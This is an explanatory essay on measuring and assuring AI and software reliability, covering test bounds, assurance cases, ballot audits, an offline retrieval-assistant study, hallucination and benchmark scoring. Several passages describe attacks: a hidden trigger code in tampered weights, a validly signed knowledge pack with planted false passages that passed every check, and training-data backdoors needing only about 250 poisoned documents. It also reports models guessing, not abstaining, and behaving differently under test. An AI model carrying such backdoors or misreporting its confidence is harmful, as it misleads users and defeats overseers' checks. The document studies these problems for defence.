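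The bound also applies to success rates. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a loop in which language models translate plain English into an engineering notation and revise the result until it passes a conformance check. On the first attempt 309 of 604 cases passed, and after revision all 604 did, which supports a success rate of at least 99.51 per cent for similar prompts. This rate covers only the conformance check, and an output can pass without describing the machine the user had in mind.

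"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If half the systems on the market failed once in 1,000 questions and the other half once in 2,000, about 5 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second would pass, so 18 per cent of the systems with a clean record would come from the worse group.

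Choosing a system after seeing the test results weakens the evidence further. If a buyer tests ten models that each get one question in 1,000 wrong on average, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will answer 2,995 test questions without a mistake, and the buyer will pick that one.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 over 50,000 queries gives 50 expected failures. The paper lists independence among its assumptions, but the expected number is still 50 if failures are linked and come in clusters.

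### Very low failure rates

Some machines must fail far less often than this. The usual target for the most critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines tested in parallel would need about 340 years. Sifakis sets a looser target for safety-critical AI, 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour, but testing one machine against it would still take about 34,000 years.

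Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot establish such rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the workarounds that engineers at NASA and elsewhere had hoped for. They used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure among them would still take 114 years on average.

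Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but that the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). They also considered running several separately written programs and taking the majority output. This would make the target much easier to establish, but only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do at such low failure rates would take just as long.

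They allowed one exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that can process each input in a tenth of a second during testing, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A language model's operators can also collect test answers quickly, by running many copies at once to get millions in a day, but marking them is slow. Three billion answers at five minutes each would keep a thousand people busy for about 125 working years.

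Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from broader evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice as well as tests. Each kind of evidence became insufficient as the requirement became stricter, and even all of it together could fall short by several orders of magnitude. They thought that society should then either do without the system or openly accept a higher risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that faster computers had made long test runs much cheaper, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now limited confidence more than the length of the runs did. They also rejected other writers' claims that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

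Engineers have not agreed on when software reliability can be quantified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* compares two standards. An avionics standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods. The general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but states that very high reliability is hard to show this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

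### Adding evidence about the design

Airliners have an excellent safety record, even though nobody has tested their software for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If people know only that a system ran for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50–50. Aircraft engineers know much more, because they have examined the design and checked each part against its requirements. The engineers present their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "this controller is safe" into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

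Conservative Bayesian inference combines such reasons with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method finds the lowest probability of future success compatible with those beliefs (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

Suppose that engineers have studied a small shutdown program closely enough to put the chance that it has no faults at 95 per cent. They know nothing about how often it fails if it does have faults. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty version passes *n* tests. After *n* clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next *n* is

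0.05(*x* − *x*²) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

If the faulty version fails often, *x* is close to 0 and the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it fails very rarely, *x* is close to 1 and the next *n* runs will probably go well too. The chance of a failure in those runs is highest near *x* = 1/2, where the formula gives 1.3 per cent. Over the next 10*n* runs, the highest chance is only 3.6 per cent.

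Most of this assurance comes from the engineers' 95 per cent confidence that the program is faultless, not from the tests. Even without tests, that confidence would limit the chance of a failure to 5 per cent. If they were only 50 per cent confident, the worst-case chance of a failure over the next *n* runs would rise to 17 per cent. If they had no such confidence and there were no other prior evidence, the method would give no useful limit.

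Bloomfield and Rushby describe how limited testing can support a system's initial use, which then provides evidence for further use. A new aircraft type might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few are flying. Given strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing without failure could support confidence in that first year, and the first year's flights then help to support confidence in the second. Early passengers bear more of the risk, and the argument fails if the prior confidence was unjustified or if later conditions differ from earlier ones.

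The same arithmetic applies to AI, but nobody has good reason for prior confidence that a large language model is free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding of its inner workings infeasible at present, and recommend relying on other components instead. For example, a hospital could let a model suggest doses and have a short conventional program reject any dose above the permitted maximum. Engineers can examine the short program thoroughly, so an assurance case can support the claim that no dose above the maximum gets through, but not that the dose suits the patient. Engineers can't write such a program for most free text, because checking the text would require understanding it.

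### What the bound assumes

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of inputs in real use and their frequencies. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to this profile, so a model has a different reliability for each profile of tasks.

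For example, suppose a document reader fails on 1 in 10,000 typed pages and 1 in 100 handwritten ones. If 1 per cent of the test pages are handwritten, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.02 per cent. In an archive where 30 per cent of the pages are handwritten, the same reader fails on 0.31 per cent, about 15 times as often.

Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that, on one measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the queries. The comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attackers' requests, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that testers can correct for a mismatch by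 weighting failures. If a type of question is twice as common in use as in the tests, each failure on it counts double. However, testers must know both frequencies, and people about to install a system in a new place can usually only guess how common each type of question will be there.

Even tests that reflect real use can miss rare triggers. Suppose a pharmacy assistant gives a dangerous answer whenever a prompt mentions one particular pair of drugs, which happens in 1 prompt out of 10,000. The chance that none of 3,000 random test prompts mentions the pair is 0.9999<sup>3000</sup>, or 74 per cent. The assistant would therefore probably pass every test, yet give about five dangerous answers a year if the pharmacy sent it 50,000 prompts.

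A deliberate trigger is worse. Someone could tamper with the weights so that the model misbehaves when it reads a particular code of 12 letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible codes, so random testing has no realistic chance of hitting the right one. But the attacker knows the code and can put it in a document that an authorised person carries across the air gap.

Testers learn more by trying to make a model misbehave than by giving it ordinary prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert team that can make 90 per cent of unsafe models misbehave but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, learning as much would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The percentages are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own by trying its methods on models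 already known to be unsafe or acceptable. The team's hundred linked attempts also count as only one trial.

Li and colleagues ask how likely the next test is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If eight kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.8 per cent. Developers tend to check this figure repeatedly and stop testing when they like it, which invalidates the usual confidence limits. Li and colleagues derive a limit that holds whenever the developer stops. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a new kind was below 10 per cent. This is a weak guarantee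 for so much testing, and it does not distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones.

A test record also covers only one version of a system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the evidence may no longer be valid when the model, its instructions or its library of documents changes. Isolation helps because no supplier can update the weights over the network, so operators who keep everything fixed can use their record for longer than users of an online service can. They still have to watch for changes in the questions people ask. The bound also assumes that the markers' reference answers are right and that the model behaves in a test as it does at work, and audits have found exceptions to both.

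Test results are not independent when the questions resemble each other. Many test sets consist of a few templates with different details filled in, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. Statisticians adjust for this approximately by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each family and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family agree. With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, 3,000 questions count as about 1,580 independent ones, so passing them all supports a failure rate below 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Its pessimistic case is a system that fails too often but whose results are so closely linked that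 it is still likely to pass every test.

### Models of open systems

The tests discussed so far had answers that somebody could check. Many isolated systems will instead predict how some part of nature will behave, and nobody can check those predictions against events that have not happened yet. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify such a model. By "verify" they meant show that the model is true of the world, not just that it meets a specification.

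Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a piece of arithmetic, everything that matters is in the premises. The flow of water under a hillside is an open system, because scientists measure the rock at only a few boreholes and estimate the rest, and rain, earthquakes or a new well may change the conditions later. When a prediction fails, the theory, the estimates or the measurements could be wrong. When it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model may have predicted the same thing.

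Two groundwater models can pass the same test even if they give different figures for how much water flows through the rock. On a given slope, a pollutant's speed is proportional to how easily the rock lets water through, divided by the share of the rock that consists of pores. One model might put these at 10 metres a day and 0.25, and another at 8 metres a day and 0.20. Both ratios are 40, so on a slope of 5 in 1,000 both models predict that the pollutant will travel 73 metres in a year. Observing that distance would support both models equally, although the first has 25 per cent more water flowing through the rock. A town that used the first model to plan its wells could run short of water if the second were correct.

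Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only partly confirm a model. More correct predictions, and more varied ones, give more reason to believe the model, but no number of them proves it.

One objection is that this applies to all of science. No finite set of observations proves a law of physics either, and engineers build bridges without such a proof. The ecologist Edward Rykiel argued in 1996 that "validated" should mean that a model performs well enough for a stated purpose, which is a test it can pass or fail. This reply answers the practical worry best for models whose predictions can be checked quickly. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, so they soon build up a long record. A model of how a nuclear waste store will behave over 10,000 years will never have such a record, and predictions about ageing plutonium also get slow feedback. The argument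 against verification is therefore a good reason not to call any of these models verified, but it does not rule out measuring a failure rate for forecasts that people can soon check.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A different problem arises when people act on a forecast and thereby alter what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose that a bridge will have delays of 45 minutes if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each minute in the published forecast *f* persuades enough drivers to stay away to cut the delay by half a minute. The delay is then

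*d* = 45 − 0.5*f*

An isolated system that learned from past traffic would forecast a delay of 45 minutes. As long as its operators kept the forecasts to themselves, its test record would be perfect. On the first day they published one, the delay would be 22.5 minutes. The air gap would not prevent this error, because the forecast reaches the drivers through people.

A forecast that comes true has to equal the delay it causes, so *f* = 45 − 0.5*f*, which gives *f* = 30. This value is called a fixed point. The operators could also find it by retraining the system after each attempt. The system would forecast 45, then 22.5, then 33.75, then about 28.1, and the error would halve each time. This works because drivers' responses change the delay by less than a minute for each minute of forecast. If they changed it by a minute and a half, with *d* = 75 − 1.5*f*, the fixed point would still be 30,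 but a forecast of 32 would lead to 27, then 34.5, then 23.25, and the error would grow with each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if the world responds weakly enough to the forecasts, compared with certain properties of the measure of error.

Some situations have no fixed point. For example, drivers might all stay away when the forecast delay is above 20 minutes, leaving a delay of 5 minutes, and all come otherwise, causing a delay of 45. Any single figure the system publishes would then be wrong, even with more data or a better model.

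A forecast can also come true by causing the harm it predicts. Suppose 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, but the lender charges more interest when the forecast is worse, so that the actual default rate is 5 per cent plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 per cent will then be exactly right. Checking it against the outcomes will reveal no error, although half of the defaults would not have happened without the forecast. To discover this, the lender would have to offer some borrowers, chosen at random, an interest rate set without using the forecast.

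### Checking after use

Election officials have a well-developed way to check a machine's work afterward. Keeping ballot-counting computers offline does not prevent wrong counts caused by programming mistakes or tampering before election day. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should have software independence, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots that voters have marked or checked make this possible because people can count them without the machine. A touch-screen system that keeps only electronic records lacks this property, however well its makers tested it.

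Counting every ballot by hand would show who won an election but takes a lot of work. In a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

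In ballot polling, auditors look only at the sampled ballots. Suppose the machines report a two-candidate race as 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The auditors start with 1, multiply it by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) for each sampled vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) for each vote for the reported loser, and stop when the product reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, the multipliers average 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported loser really won, the chance is smaller still. When the reported result is correct, the audit takes about 610 ballots on average. Li and colleagues use a similar running product to decide when developers may stop testing.

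Ballot comparison needs fewer paper ballots, because officials compare each one with the machine's record of that same ballot. An error on one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by giving a vote for one candidate to the other. So if the machines reported a 10-point lead for a candidate who actually tied or lost, they must have misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots. In that case, the chance that *n* random comparisons show no error is at most 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. This is the zero-failure bound again, with *p* = 0.05. Stark's usual method starts with slightly more than 60 ballots so that it copes better with a few harmless discrepancies.

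The gap grows in close races. For a margin of 1 point, comparison takes about 600 ballots and polling about 60,000. Comparison is only possible if the machine keeps a separate record of each ballot that officials can match to the paper. Both methods depend on the paper, so if someone has removed or added ballots in storage, even a perfect audit will confirm the wrong result.

Users of an isolated AI system can use the same method when they have original records to compare with the output. Suppose a clinic uses a model to copy dates of birth from 10,000 referral letters. Staff could draw 299 letters at random and check the model's output against them. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 dates are wrong. They do not have to guess the operational profile, because the sample comes from the letters the model processed, and the result does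 not depend on how the model behaves in tests. The result covers only that batch, so the clinic will need a new sample for the next one.

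## Experiments on models cut off from outside information

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran small language models without a network connection on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap, pocket-sized computer. They measured how well the models answered questions and tested several automatic checks on the answers.

They sort systems into five levels of connectivity. The scale is their own proposal, not an established standard.

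| Level | Connection | How new knowledge arrives |
|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent link to the cloud, where the model may run | The provider updates it continuously |
| C1, edge-assisted | The model runs locally, with the cloud as a fallback | Frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, connects from time to time | Scheduled synchronisation |
| C3, disconnected | No routine two-way connection | Signed updates through a controlled channel, such as a data diode |
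| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection | People carry updates in by hand |

For systems near the bottom of the table, attackers have fewer chances to get in over a network, so the main dangers are tampered updates, removable media and insiders.

The experiment imitated C4. The software ran in a sealed-off part of the operating system with no network access, and a test request to the outside failed. This shows that the assistant works without a connection, but not how it would cope with an infected disk or a dishonest staff member.

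### An offline assistant and its checks

The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The store held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles in SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of reading comprehension questions. The software turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. In the main tests, it put the three passages most similar to the question into the prompt, with instructions to answer only from them and to reply that the question was unanswerable if they did not contain the answer.

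Of the 300 questions, 100 had an answer in the store. Another 100 were on topics the store covered, but SQuAD's question writers had written them so that the relevant passage did not answer them. The last 100 were about seven articles that the researchers had left out of the store. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, all far smaller than the leading commercial models.

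The retrieval-score gate makes the system abstain, or decline to answer, if the best passage is not similar enough to the question. It does this before anyone sees an answer. To set the threshold, the researchers took a random half of the questions and found the score that about one in ten answerable questions fell below. With 50 answerable questions, this is the fifth-lowest score. They repeated this for 2,000 random halves and used the average threshold, 0.50.

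A common measure of such a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen question that the system should decline. Suppose two answerable questions score 0.70 and 0.55, and two that it should decline score 0.60 and 0.40. The answerable question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative score has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

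The gate's AUROC was 0.97 for questions about the missing articles but only 0.68 for unanswerable questions on familiar topics. Among questions not used to set the threshold, it blocked 88 per cent of those about the missing articles and 28 per cent of the unanswerable ones on familiar topics. A store that includes an article about Warsaw will have passages similar to almost any question about Warsaw, whether or not they answer it.

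The output validator is a rule that treats a reply with a citation number but no answer as an abstention. The smallest model gave 90 such replies to the 300 questions. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis define risk as the share of answered questions that the model did not answer correctly. Without the validator, the empty replies count as answers, so the model had 113 failures in 140 answers, a risk of 0.81. With the validator, it had 23 failures in 50 answers, a risk of 0.46. The validator keeps the empty replies from users, but it does not remove any of the 23 false answers.

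The entailment check uses another small model to judge whether a passage supports the answer. Software first combines the question and answer into a statement, so that "What is Warsaw's symbol?" and "the mermaid" become "Warsaw's symbol is the mermaid". The check hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64. Clumsy rewriting was part of the reason, and a larger model might do better. Searching the passages for the answer's words did not help either. When the largest model answered unanswerable questions on familiar topics, the words of its answer matched a passage in 22 of 23 cases.

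| Model | Correct, of 100 answerable questions | Unanswerable questions on familiar topics declined | The same, with validator and gate | Risk | Risk with validator and gate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 27 | 47% | 89% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 10 s |
| 3 billion | 75 | 66% | 72% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 22 s |
| 7 billion | 75 | 71% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 50 s |

With both checks, the largest model still answered 16 of the 100 unanswerable questions on familiar topics. It also gave seven fewer correct answers with the gate. The two larger models tie on correct answers only because any reply containing the reference answer counts as correct. Under a stricter rule that penalises extra words, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 31 and the 7-billion-parameter model scores 74.

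More passages did not always help. When the researchers gave the 3-billion-parameter model five passages instead of three, its correct answers fell from 75 to 52, although the right passage was in the prompt just as often. They suspect that the extra passages distracted the model, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

These results come from one device, one family of models and one set of English Wikipedia questions. The 0.97 depends on which seven articles the researchers left out. They did not check the "unanswerable" questions against all 950 passages, so some may have had answers, and some of those 22 matches may have been right. Each question ran once per set-up, so the study did not measure reliability across repeated runs. The researchers work for a company that sells software in this field, though they have released their code and data. The percentages would probably change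 a lot with other documents, but the reason the gate is weak applies more generally, since similarity to a question is not evidence that a passage answers it.

### Updates that pass every check

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis keep an offline assistant up to date with "knowledge packs", which bundle new documents with their search index. Each pack has a digital signature that lets the device confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Checking a pack took about 4.5 milliseconds, while processing the same passages on the device took 29 minutes, so it makes sense for a publisher to build packs off the device.

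A signature doesn't show that a pack is current. A check of signatures and file contents accepted six of the nine packs that the device should have refused, including an expired pack, an older version and one signed with a withdrawn key. A stricter check, which also covered version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility, rejected all nine. Because of a bug, the researchers' first version of the stricter check accepted a pack signed with the withdrawn key if the pack was labelled as signed with the current one.

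They then built a pack that was properly signed but contained false information. For each of 30 questions that the 3-billion model had answered correctly, they added five short passages asserting a wrong answer. The pack passed every update check, and correct answers fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, abstained 15 times and gave some other answer once.

The gate failed because the false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so they scored 0.80 on average, well above the threshold. The entailment check failed because a false passage does support the false answer it asserts. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed every check on the output. The attack added 150 false passages to 950 real ones, enough that an alert editor might well have noticed them. The experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the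 documents before the publisher signs them, because no later check in this system tests whether they are true.

### With and without web access

The Raspberry Pi study had no online condition, so it cannot show how much accuracy the models lost by working offline. A direct comparison would test one model on the same questions with search on and then off.

Some older OpenAI figures allow a rough comparison of GPT-4o with and without web search. The company's SimpleQA benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions. In 2024 GPT-4o, without search, answered about 38 per cent correctly, got about 61 per cent wrong and declined about 1 per cent. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90 per cent correct for a version of GPT-4o that it had trained to search the web. The two versions differed in more than their access to search, and the benchmark favours search because its designers looked for obscure questions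 that models got wrong but people could answer by looking online. A clinic that mostly asks its assistant to rephrase letters would lose far less by disconnecting it from the web.

Models that can search the web still make factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real ChatGPT conversations in which models could browse the web. GPT-5 with extended reasoning got 4.5 per cent of its factual claims wrong, and 4.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. The older o3 got 12.7 per cent of its claims wrong, and 22 per cent of its responses contained a major error. Both models could search, so access to search does not explain the large difference between them. The error rate also depends on the type of question. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rates range from 0.6 to 5.7 per cent across five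 models and three sets of test prompts. These figures are not comparable with SimpleQA's, which are based on wrong answers rather than wrong claims within long answers.

The benchmark company Artificial Analysis tests the factual recall of 2026 models with AA-Omniscience. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future puts GPT-5.5's accuracy on the test at 57 per cent, a record at the time. Together, these second-hand figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of all the questions wrongly, and that abstentions and partial answers made up only about 6 per cent.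 Such rare abstention is a problem in an isolated system, because operators can supply missing information only if the system reports the gap instead of inventing an answer.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination in two parts. The first is statistical and concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The second concerns the tests that developers use afterwards.

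A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help predict the next one. If a model has to sort true birthday claims from false ones for people who never appeared in its training text, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. For these birthdays that comes to nearly 100 per cent, as expected from picking one date out of 365.

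To estimate how often such questions come up, they use the Good-Turing method, which Li and colleagues applied to unseen kinds of failure. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *N* the number of training examples and *E* the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For facts without a pattern, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

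The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model gives to its favoured outputs and how often those outputs occur in the kind of text it learned from. If 20 per cent of 100 million birthday examples appear only once, *E* is 364 and *δ* is zero, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. With a million examples, this minimum falls to 8 per cent. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but real training text does.

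A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated, which means having a large *δ*. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" is badly calibrated but makes no errors. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, but later training need not. Live in the Future overstates the findings when it cites this research to describe GPT-5.5's result as "structurally inevitable". OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

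Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for how little models abstain, even after all their later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they end up favouring versions that guess.

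They propose deducting points for errors and saying so in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold *t* of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

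Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried a version of this on four leading models with SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

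| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The models ran at their default settings, so these are not offline results, but they do show that accuracy scores can hide differences in the number of wrong answers. The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds, yet a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the version with the safeguard lower. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy but moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 if each wrong answer loses a point.

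Telling the models about the scoring was enough to improve their scores. In these runs, the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which makes guessing worthwhile in the same cases as a one-point penalty for errors. Scored with that penalty, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. Operators of an isolated system can write such a prompt without changing the weights. *I-CALM* (2026) develops a related method that also leaves the model unchanged.

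The remedy has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues concede. Users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so a model that abstains well when told the stakes may still guess in ordinary use. All four models without the safeguard were too confident even when the prompt stated that abstaining earned 0.75 or 0.9 points, which is equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for errors. They would have scored higher by never answering.

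*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about scoring but also blames the human raters whose preferences guide later training, since they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If that is right, new benchmarks will not be enough. The experiments show that scoring changes which version of a model looks better, and that stated scoring rules change behaviour. They do not test the central causal claim, because none of them compared a model trained under the old scoring with one trained under the new to see whether the second guessed less.

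Readers cannot reliably identify wrong answers from a model's tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used hedges such as "I think" in 24.7 per cent of wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of right ones. Of the unhedged answers, 40 per cent were wrong, and hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 as a warning sign, where 0.5 is chance. In 471 attempts to answer questions that left out who or what they were about, the models stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing only 27 times.

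### What the weights already contain

A disconnected model keeps what it has already learned, which matters when people test a forecasting system on past events. If a bank asks an isolated model to "predict" last year's share prices, and the training text included last year's financial news, the model may score well without any ability to forecast.

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge stops. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on this date, because developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date and do not guarantee that the model has no later information. The date may cover only pretraining, while user feedback collected afterwards adds traces of later events. The instructions that a developer adds to every prompt can also contain later information. The paper recommends treating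 the model's release date as the latest possible cutoff, unless the developer has updated those instructions since.

One easy approach is to tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts which state that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. These prompts do not change the model's weights, so at most they can stop it from using later information it learned in training.

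A more thorough approach is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one such model, TypewriterLM, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events before a model's cutoff measure its knowledge, while correct answers about later events suggest that later text has leaked into the training data. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs.

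The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out leaks, because a model may have read about an event and still fail to recall it. Suppose a model recalls 30 per cent of the events it has read about, and text on five later events leaked into its training data. If recall is independent from one event to the next, the chance that it recalls none of the five is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 per cent. This chance is higher for a model with weaker recall, so a clean result from such a model is weaker evidence that nothing leaked. The test is also biased towards events that modern models know about, because a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, selected the events and marked the answers.

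Later information can also leak in when developers train a model to hold a conversation, because the example conversations are usually recent. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) filters these examples for models that should know nothing from after 1999. The filter also has to catch subjects that existed by then but became important only later. For example, Google dates from 1998, but a conversation that treats it as the obvious way to look something up belongs to a later decade.

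Documents that operators collect for an isolated system can also contain information from after the cutoff. Search engines can filter pages by date, but an old page may contain later additions. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model to rate each passage for later information and for how much that information would help answer the question. The rating covers secrets from before the cutoff that were revealed only afterwards, which a simple check of the dates in the text would miss.

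### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant material in training text by publishing web pages that a developer may collect. They hope the resulting model will behave normally until a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor. They used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

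Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless and easy to measure. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

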